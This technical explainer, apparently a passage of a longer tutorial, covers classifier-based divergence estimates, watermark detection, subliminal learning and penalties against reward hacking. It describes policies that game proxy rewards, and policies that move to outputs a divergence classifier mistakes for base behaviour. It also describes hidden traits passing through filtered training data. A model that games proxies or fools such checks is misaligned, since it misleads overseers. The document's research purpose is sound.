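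To make repeats unlikely, the construction filters only responses with high empirical entropy, which is −log₂ of the response's probability. It returns predictable responses unmarked. Christ and colleagues show that every undetectable scheme must do the same, because if a prompt has only one answer, any change to that answer is visible.

This filter is slow, and it wrongly flags one in 2^b unmarked texts. Their main construction avoids both problems by working on one bit of the text at a time:

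1. Generate the start of the response with ordinary randomness until it has enough entropy that it will almost certainly never occur again.
2. For each later bit, apply the secret function to that opening and the bit's position to get a number between 0 and 1.
3. Output 1 if this number is at most the model's probability of a 1, and 0 otherwise.

The model's probabilities are unchanged, and only the source of randomness differs. A detector with the key recomputes the numbers and scores each bit. The score averages 1 in unmarked text and 1 plus the bit's entropy (in nats) in marked text. Christ and colleagues prove that this scheme is undetectable without the key for any language model if one-way functions exist.

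The shift is large for anyone who has the key. Once the opening is fixed, the key determines the rest of the response, so the KL from the base, averaged over keys, is about equal to the entropy of the rest. If that entropy is 300 bits (208 nats), a classifier without the key would still measure a KL of roughly zero.

### How detectable deployed watermarks are

The watermarks that companies use come with no proof that efficient classifiers can't detect them, and tests designed for them can sometimes find them. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text marks text from the Gemini app, and Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude uses a version of it. According to Anthropic, readers can't distinguish marked text from unmarked text.

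General comparisons of quality support this. In *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), a judge compared marked and unmarked responses to 500 open-ended prompts. It called most pairs a tie, and the marked responses had overall win rates of 50.1% and 51.5%. Marked responses were also about as similar in meaning to unmarked responses as unmarked responses were to each other. With the watermark, one of two models passed coding tests slightly less often, 60.7% of the time instead of 63.8%.

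More specific tests do much better. SynthID-Text applies its secret function to the last few tokens. Short sequences of tokens recur, which violates the condition that inputs never repeat, and each time a sequence recurs, the watermark favours the same next words. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) developed a test for this kind of pattern in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*. They asked a model to complete a sentence with a random choice from four words, varied the start of the sentence and the digits just before the choice, and checked whether the digits shifted the choice in the same way for different starts.

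With this test and two others, they detected all three of the most popular kinds of watermark on open models, for an estimated $3 or less per test. They found no evidence of watermarks in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro. They thought the scheme of Christ and colleagues had a theoretical guarantee but was not yet practical. In *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024) then detected SynthID-Text on a model they ran themselves.

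Deployed models have been harder to test. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) ran the published test in ten configurations on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked, and never detected a watermark. Desyatirikov then had the model write a 40-digit number before choosing a word, and varied only the last digit. The average share of the favourite word differed by up to 0.57 between digits, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 for two Claude models that were not yet watermarked. Under the planned analysis, the result was still "inconclusive", because Fable refused the prompts for some digits more often than for others.

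Stronger evidence came when Anthropic listed Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 as watermarked too. On the same prompts, the figure for Sonnet 5 rose from 0.12 to 0.47, with a pattern across digits much like Fable's. Haiku 4.5 showed no such change, and nobody has explained why. An unwatermarked open model also reached 0.59 on this test, so a large figure alone is weak evidence of a watermark. The before-and-after comparison of Sonnet 5 makes a watermark the most likely explanation.

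A general classifier could easily miss a shift like this, but it isn't cryptographically hidden. Someone who knew roughly how the watermark worked could design a test for it.

### Is ordinary selection like this?

One objection is that nobody selects a model's outputs with a pseudorandom function. Reward models and human raters respond to features such as length, tone and correctness, and selecting on these produces detectable differences. For example, Sun and colleagues' classifier easily distinguished a base model's outputs from those of its instruction-tuned version.

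I think the objection is right about most selection. But an easily computed selection rule isn't enough to make the shift detectable, since anyone with the key can easily compute the secret score too. Someone who sees only the outputs must be able to learn the rule. A reward model's weights are also secret, but they come from training on human judgements, so another network trained on similar text can probably learn to imitate much of the model's behaviour. This is an empirical claim, and no theorem guarantees it.

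The generator argument implies that we can't trust a low measured divergence just because the classifier is powerful, however large the network or the sample. We also need some reason to believe that the selection acted on properties the classifier can learn. The argument doesn't imply that low measured divergences are usually wrong.

### Subliminal learning

Ordinary training data can carry a shift that filters miss. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher's outputs even though they seem to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, follow the usual procedure:

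1. Instruct a teacher model to love an animal, such as wolves, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard every response that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. Fine-tune a student on 10,000 of the remaining responses, without showing it the teacher's instruction.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

Before fine-tuning, 8.9% of the student's answers mentioned wolves. Afterwards, up to 50.4% did when the student had its default system prompt throughout, and up to 97.9% did when the prompt instead called it ChatGPT.

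The effect also occurs with ordinary prose. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher paraphrased existing text, and strict filters removed unfaithful paraphrases. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted the preference.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in eight new tasks, but other work shows that it is far from universal. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that its strength depends on the trait, the task and the model, and that one model, Ministral, did not show it at all. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the model's weights instead of using LoRA, a method that trains only a small add-on. With LoRA,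 the effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size. It mostly disappeared if the system prompt at test time differed from the one used in training.

These shifts are computationally distinguishable from ordinary outputs, because training a student on the responses and asking about its favourite animal is an efficient test of where they came from. By the replacement argument above, if this test nearly always works with 10,000 responses, some efficient test on single responses must have an advantage of at least about 1 in 10,000. That may be an accuracy of only 50.005%, which an ordinary test set could not distinguish from chance. Small differences can still add up, since a KL of 0.001 nats per response comes to 10 nats over 10,000 independent responses.

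The filters in these experiments also checked only for mentions of the trait or for unfaithful paraphrases, whereas a density-ratio classifier would learn from any difference between the teacher's outputs and the base model's. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the effect to one direction in the teacher's internal activations and finds that removing this direction when generating the training data prevents the transfer. The method in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* could also identify and prevent the transfer without harming performance on the task. With access to the teacher and its instruction, we could compute the exact ratio from token probabilities, as in the first section.

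### Accuracy on a chosen collection of sets

Since no efficient method can get every output's ratio right, Gopalan and colleagues ask for accuracy on sets of outputs instead. They start with a collection 𝒞 of sets whose membership is easy to test. For a language model, 𝒞 could include the set of refusals, the set of responses that contain code, or every set that a decision tree of a certain depth can define.

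The simplest requirement is multi-accuracy. Reweighting the base outputs by the estimated ratio r̂ should give each set C in the collection its correct share of selected outputs, to within α:

|E_q[r̂ · 1_C] − p(C)| ≤ α,

where 1_C is 1 for outputs in C and 0 for others. This is the reweighting check from the second section, applied to every set in the collection.

Multi-accuracy isn't enough, because it doesn't constrain how r̂ varies within a set. Gopalan and colleagues show this with two-bit strings. We can think of one bit as whether a response is long and the other as whether it contains a list. The collection has four sets: long responses, short responses, responses with a list and responses without one.

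| Response | Share of base outputs | Share of selected outputs | True ratio | Multi-accurate estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, no list | 25% | 0% | 0 | 0.56 |
| Short, with list | 25% | 37.5% | 1.5 | 0.94 |
| Long, no list | 25% | 37.5% | 1.5 | 0.94 |
| Long, with list | 25% | 25% | 1 | 1.56 |

The maximum-entropy estimate is the multi-accurate reweighting closest to the base distribution in KL divergence. It gives all four sets exactly the right share, but its ratio is above 1 only for long responses with lists, whose share did not change. The two kinds of response that did become more common get ratios below 1.

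Gopalan and colleagues therefore propose sandwiching bounds. For every set C in the collection,

p(C)/q(C) ≤ E_p[r̂ | C] ≤ E_p[r | C].

The middle term is the average estimated ratio among selected outputs in C. The lower bound prevents missed changes. If refusals became ten times as common, selected refusals must have an average estimated ratio of at least 10. The upper bound prevents false alarms, because the average estimated ratio can't exceed the average true ratio. In the example, long responses became 1.25 times as common, but their average estimated ratio is only 1.19, so the lower bound fails. With 45 independent copies of this pair of features, the estimate can be ten times too low.

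A multicalibrated partition satisfies these bounds. It divides all outputs into groups and gives every output in a group S the same ratio, r̂ = p(S)/q(S). It is α-multicalibrated if, for every group S and every set C in the collection,

|p(C | S) − q(C | S)| ≤ α.

Within a group, the sets in the collection show almost no difference between selected and base outputs. In the example, three groups are enough: responses that are long and have a list (ratio 1), those with exactly one of these features (ratio 1.5), and those with neither (ratio 0). All three ratios are correct.

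The proof is short when α = 0. Among base outputs in both C and S, the true ratio then averages exactly r̂. It follows that

E_p[r̂ | C] = E_q[r̂² | C] / E_q[r̂ | C].

The average of a square is at least the square of the average, so this is at least E_q[r̂ | C], which equals p(C)/q(C). Averaging never increases the mean square, so replacing r̂ by r in the numerator can only increase it, which gives the upper bound.

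To find such a partition, Gopalan and colleagues start with a single group and train a classifier to tell selected from base outputs within it. If the classifier finds a set whose share differs enough between the two, they split the group along that set and repeat. When there are too many groups, they merge those with similar ratios. They set aside regions where p or q has too few samples, which weakens the guarantee slightly. The process ends because splitting increases the divergence the partition captures, which cannot exceed KL(p‖q).

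An estimate can meet the guarantee and still miss an enormous shift. In the pseudorandom-generator example, every efficiently testable set has almost the same probability under the selected distribution as under the base, so an estimate that puts all strings in one group with r̂ = 1 is multicalibrated to within a negligible α. This estimate satisfies the sandwiching bounds, up to a negligible error, even though the true ratio of every selected string is 2^872.

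Rare sets are a more practical problem. For α above zero, the lower bound can fail by up to 2α E_q[r̂²]/p(C). If E_q[r̂²] is 8.26, as in ordinary best-of-16, and C makes up 10% of selected outputs, an α of 0.003 keeps this error to about 0.5. If C makes up 0.1%, keeping the same error requires an α of about 0.00003, and measuring such small differences within a group takes on the order of a billion samples. For a single rare set that we can name in advance, counting how often it occurs in each sample takes far less data.

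## Measuring divergence while a policy is trained against the measurement

In the earlier sections, the classifier measured a selected distribution that already existed. A developer can also use the estimated divergence as a penalty during training, to keep a policy close to its base while its reward increases. Training then favours changes that lower the estimate. The policy can lower it by moving back toward the base distribution, but also by moving to outputs that the classifier mistakes for samples from the base, in which case the true divergence may rise.

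The top-half classifier from the sixth section can fail in this way. Its only input is whether an output scores in the top half of base outputs, and for best-of-16 it gives a KL of 0.693 nats and a χ² of 1. A policy that produces only outputs from the top 0.1% has a true KL of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, and a true χ² of 999, but the classifier still gives 0.693 and 1. Since this policy earns higher scores than best-of-16 for the same penalty, training will move toward it. If the top 0.1% are bad outputs that the scoring rule scores too highly, all of this policy's outputs are bad, compared with 1.59% of best-of-16's.

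### Occupancy measures

Classifier penalties are mostly for agents that act over many steps. The formula for a policy's occupancy measure, which the first section introduced, is

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) E[Σ γ^t 1{s_t = s, a_t = a}],

where the sum runs over time steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The indicator is 1 if the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t, and the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. The factor 1 − γ makes the values sum to one, so μ_π is a probability distribution over pairs of states and actions. The average reward under μ_π is the agent's expected discounted reward, multiplied by 1 − γ. We can therefore treat training as selection, with the base policy's occupancy measure as q and the trained policy's as p.

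Comparing two policies' actions one state at a time can miss a large shift in the states they visit. Suppose an agent starts in a safe state and has a 1% chance per step of entering a bad state, which it can't leave. With γ = 0.99, the bad state makes up 49.7% of its occupancy measure. If a new policy raises the chance to 2%, the KL between the two policies' actions in the safe state is only 0.004 nats, but the bad state's share rises to 66.4%. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that penalizing the divergence between action probabilities can't guarantee safety in general. For any f-divergence and any increasing function of it, there is an environment in which some policy beats the base on the penalized objective but does worse on the true reward.

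This problem doesn't arise for a language model that gives one response per prompt. Training doesn't change the prompts, so the divergence between occupancy measures equals the average divergence between responses. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two divergences to differ once developers train models on long conversations or tool use.

### A guarantee on the true reward

A proxy reward is the measurable reward that a developer optimizes in place of the true one. Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that the base policy visits. We write ρ for this correlation because r is the density ratio here. The definition doesn't limit how much the two rewards can differ on states and actions that the base policy never visits.

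Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as optimizing a proxy and ending with less true reward than the base policy. In their traffic simulation, the true reward is a short commute and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated when cars drive normally, but a policy that optimizes speed alone stops a car on the on-ramp forever so that highway traffic never has to slow down for merging cars.

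Let G be the gain in true reward over the base policy and G̃ the gain in proxy reward, each in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Their theorem states that

G ≥ (1/ρ) [G̃ − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)],

where χ² is the divergence of the trained policy's occupancy measure from the base policy's. It requires that the trained policy visit only states and actions that the base policy sometimes visits.

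The proof uses the same covariance argument as the first section's limit on bad outputs. We rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under q, then subtract ρ times the true reward from the proxy. The difference has mean 0 and variance 1 − ρ² under q. Its average under p, which is G̃ − ρG, equals its covariance under q with the density ratio. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this covariance is at most √((1 − ρ²) χ²), and rearranging gives the theorem.

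This suggests maximizing

proxy reward − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − ρ²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy. The base policy has a χ² of zero and pays no penalty, so any policy that beats it on this objective also has a higher true reward. There may be no such policy, though. Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments in which some policy improves both rewards but none improves the penalized objective.

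### Training the policy and the classifier together

Since this χ² is hard to compute directly, as the first section explained, Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it with a classifier, in an algorithm they call Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO):

1. Run the current policy and the base policy, and record the states and actions of each.
2. Train a classifier with the logistic loss to tell the two sets apart. Its logit d̂ estimates ln r.
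3. Average e^d̂ − 1 over the current policy's data to estimate χ².
4. Subtract λ(e^d̂ − 1)/√χ̂² from the proxy reward of each state and action, where χ̂² is the estimate from step 3.
5. Update the policy on the adjusted rewards with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement-learning method), then return to step 1.

The expression in step 4 comes from differentiating λ√χ² with respect to the policy. An action that leads to unusual states lowers the rewards that follow, so the policy learns to avoid it.

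Exponentiating the logit makes the penalty very sensitive to a few large values, so Laidlaw and colleagues cap the penalty on any single state and action. Without the cap, training failed with numerical errors. They also leave out the highest and lowest 1% of values when averaging in step 3.

### Results in five environments

The method was tested in five environments: traffic control, setting lockdown levels in a simulated pandemic, giving insulin to a simulated diabetes patient, a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes, and a language model. Each had a true reward for evaluation and a flawed proxy for training. The insulin proxy, for instance, prioritizes the cost of insulin over the patient's health.

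The table shows the median true reward over five random seeds, with each method's best penalty coefficient. Higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | χ² penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | KL penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −1.25 | −0.93 |
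| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −11.73 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −48.9 | −43.4 |
| Tomato grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 6.86 | 8.54 |

The advantage of occupancy measures is clearest in glucose monitoring. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step has nearly the same action probabilities as the base policy, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Penalizing divergence in action probabilities therefore left the policy slightly worse than the base, while penalizing divergence in occupancy achieved most of the improvement available from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task, the occupancy penalty achieved only about a tenth of the available improvement.

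In the language-model experiment, the model's response probabilities are computable, so Laidlaw and colleagues put the exact ratio for each sampled response into the loss instead of estimating it with a classifier. The true reward was 16.37 for the base model, 9.16 after training without a penalty, 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a χ² penalty. These results support χ² as a penalty, but they don't show how well a classifier would have estimated it.

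### If the estimated χ² is too low

The theorem holds for the true χ², and an underestimate makes the guaranteed gain too large. For example, if the proxy reward is the base quantile u and ρ = 0.7, best-of-16 raises the proxy by 1.53 standard deviations. With the true χ² of 7.26, the theorem's lower bound on the change in true reward is −0.57 standard deviations, so it doesn't guarantee a gain. But if the classifier is underconfident, with r̂ = r^0.5, the average in step 3 gives a χ² of 1.72, and the lower bound becomes a gain of 0.84. This bound is wrong, because best-of-16 lowers the average of one possible true reward with this correlation by 0.51.

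Trimming can hide a rare but extreme shift. Suppose a policy spends 0.5% of its time in states that are 10,000 times rarer under the base policy, and otherwise behaves like the base policy. The true χ² is then about 50, but trimming discards all of those states, so the estimate is about zero. This doesn't weaken the penalty within the algorithm, because χ̂² is in the denominator, but it would matter if someone put the trimmed estimate into the theorem. The cap does weaken the penalty, because the penalty stops increasing once the ratio reaches the cap, however rare the states are under the base policy. In practice, making the cap ten times larger or smaller changed the results very little.

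One of their results departs from the theory. The largest coefficient they tried for glucose equals σ, which is large enough for the guarantee to hold at any ρ. With an exact χ², a policy that beat the base policy on the penalized objective would also have beaten it on true reward. Instead, the median true reward was −113.3 thousand, well below the base policy's −72.6 thousand. Perhaps the estimated penalty was wrong, or PPO ended at a policy that did worse on the objective than its starting policy. The theorem also uses discounted rewards, which may matter if the reported rewards are not discounted.

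With a well-chosen coefficient, true reward rose above the base policy's in all four environments that used the classifier, whatever the errors in χ². For this purpose, the classifier only has to penalize reward hacking more than useful changes, and a patient with wildly abnormal glucose levels is easy to recognize. Laidlaw and colleagues also found that the classifier's logits agreed well with the exact log-ratios of states in the glucose environment.

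This is good evidence that the penalty works as a training method, but weaker evidence that the estimate works as a measurement. Even the evidence for the penalty is limited, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best coefficient by looking at the true reward, which a developer who needs a proxy can't do. In traffic control, halving the best coefficient increased the standard deviation between seeds from 0.06 to 30.28 thousand, and halving it again lowered the median from −1.35 to −54.35 thousand.

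### Training against the worst possible true reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same definition but train against the worst true reward that has correlation ρ with the proxy. After rescaling, any such reward is ρ times the proxy plus √(1 − ρ²) times some other quantity W, which has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the proxy under the base policy. The worst W is as low as possible where the policy goes more often than the base did. This gives

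G ≥ ρG̃ − √(1 − ρ²) √(χ² − G̃²).

The part of the shift that raised the proxy, G̃², no longer counts as a risk. The result is the exact worst case, so it can't be lower than the earlier bound. For best-of-16 with ρ = 0.7, it is the −0.51 above, compared with −0.57 from the earlier bound.

They also found that ORPO's original code barely trained its classifier. In traffic control, the classifier's loss stayed near 1.4 throughout. A classifier that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of 2 ln 2, or 1.39, because the loss adds the averages for the two classes. In their own runs, which used many more updates per round, the loss fell from 1.4 to below 0.2. If a loss of 0.2 held on new data, it would imply a JS divergence of at least 0.59 nats, out of a maximum of 0.693, and a KL divergence of at least 3 nats. The two sets of runs involved different policies, so the gap in loss doesn't measure the original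 classifier's error. Still, a chance-level loss would be surprising from a well-trained classifier, because the policy's rewards differed clearly from the base policy's.

Liu and colleagues also ran ORPO with the fuller classifier training so they could separate the effect of the classifier from that of the new objective. The table shows the true rewards in their runs. Only the glucose figures are in thousands.

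| Environment | Base policy | ORPO | ORPO, classifier trained longer | Worst-case objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.06 | −11.01 |
| Glucose | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 |
| Tomato grid world | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 |

In the pandemic environment, the original ORPO did worse than the base policy, which is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' own definition, although they had reported an improvement. With longer classifier training, ORPO did better than the base policy. Longer training also raised the true reward slightly in the glucose environment, but lowered it in the other two. A more accurate penalty may also discourage useful changes. Liu and colleagues leave this question open, but report that longer training improved worst-case rewards and reduced visits to states and actions that the base policy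 never reached.

On the scale used for the worst-case figures, the base policy scores 0. The worst-case objective gave −268 in traffic, −63 in the pandemic, −1.71 for glucose and −1.37 in the grid world. The original ORPO scored far lower at the same ρ. But because the worst-case objective's four figures are all negative, the theorem doesn't rule out reward hacking for any of the policies trained with it. Nor does it guarantee their higher true rewards, which are an experimental finding.

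A worst case of −268 corresponds to a χ² of at least about 79,000, and that number also comes from a classifier. The figures leave out states and actions for which the classifier's output is infinite. Liu and colleagues interpret an infinite output as meaning that the base policy never visits them. They found no such states or actions in the pandemic and glucose environments, but warn that the classifier may have failed to recognize rare events.

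A practical advantage of the method is that ρ is chosen by the worst-case reward, without needing the true reward. In traffic control, only two of the nine values of ρ tried produced a policy better than the base policy, and this rule picked one of them.

### Imitation with the same classifier

ORPO's classifier comes from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. GAIL trains a classifier to distinguish an expert's states and actions from a learner's, and rewards the learner for behaviour that the classifier labels as the expert's. Later work extended GAIL to f-divergences in general.

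*Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bourdrez, Vérine and Cappé, 2026) applies a related idea to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. A policy chooses settings during generation, such as how much fresh noise to add. Each iteration retrains both the policy and a classifier that compares the partly finished images with real images containing the same amount of noise. For 64-pixel images, one training run used up to 18 times less compute than a grid search over the settings.

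The important difference is that an imitator's entire reward comes from the classifier. A perfect imitator would reduce the classifier to chance. A weak classifier may leave the imitation incomplete, but nothing else in the objective pulls the learner toward the classifier's errors. A proxy reward pulls the learner toward an error whenever that error coincides with a high proxy score.

As an imitator improves, its density ratios also become easier to estimate because they approach 1. A policy trained on a proxy reward settles where additional reward no longer outweighs the penalty for diverging, which may be far from the base. In both cases, the classifier can push the policy in a useful direction while greatly underestimating the KL divergence, as the classifiers that Rosca and colleagues tested did.

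### Why a fresh classifier is a better check

The variational bound from the third section holds for any fixed function T, so the classifier used in training still gives a valid lower bound for the finished policy on new samples. But training has pushed the policy toward behaviour for which this particular T gives a low value, so the bound may be very loose. A fresh classifier is fitted to the finished policy, which never had a chance to adapt to it:

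1. Stop training the policy and draw new samples from it and from the base.
2. Train several classifiers from new random weights until the validation loss stops falling. Vary the architecture and the input.
3. Choose one on the validation set and compute its lower bound on the test set.
4. Compute the old classifier's bound on the same test set. If the fresh one is clearly higher, the old classifier missed part of the shift.

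Varying the classifier's input matters as much as training a new classifier from scratch. In the example that opened this section, a newly trained top-half classifier would still give 0.693 nats, but one that receives the exact score could approach 6.9 nats with enough samples. No efficient classifier would help with the cryptographic shifts in the previous section.

The evidence for this check is indirect. The longer training by Liu and colleagues suggests how much an undertrained classifier can miss, but the policy was still changing during that training. Laidlaw and colleagues tried updating the policy before the classifier in each round, which meant the penalty came from a slightly outdated classifier. In the pandemic environment, the true reward fell from −10.68 to −11.51 and varied more between seeds, while results in the other environments changed little.

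A fresh classifier also loses some of its independence if developers use it repeatedly. If they adjust the penalty and retrain until the check gives a low divergence estimate, they are selecting policies whose divergence this kind of classifier fails to detect. New samples for each attempt prevent them from exploiting chance features of one test set, but not weaknesses that all the classifiers share. It therefore helps to reserve one classifier design for testing the final policy.
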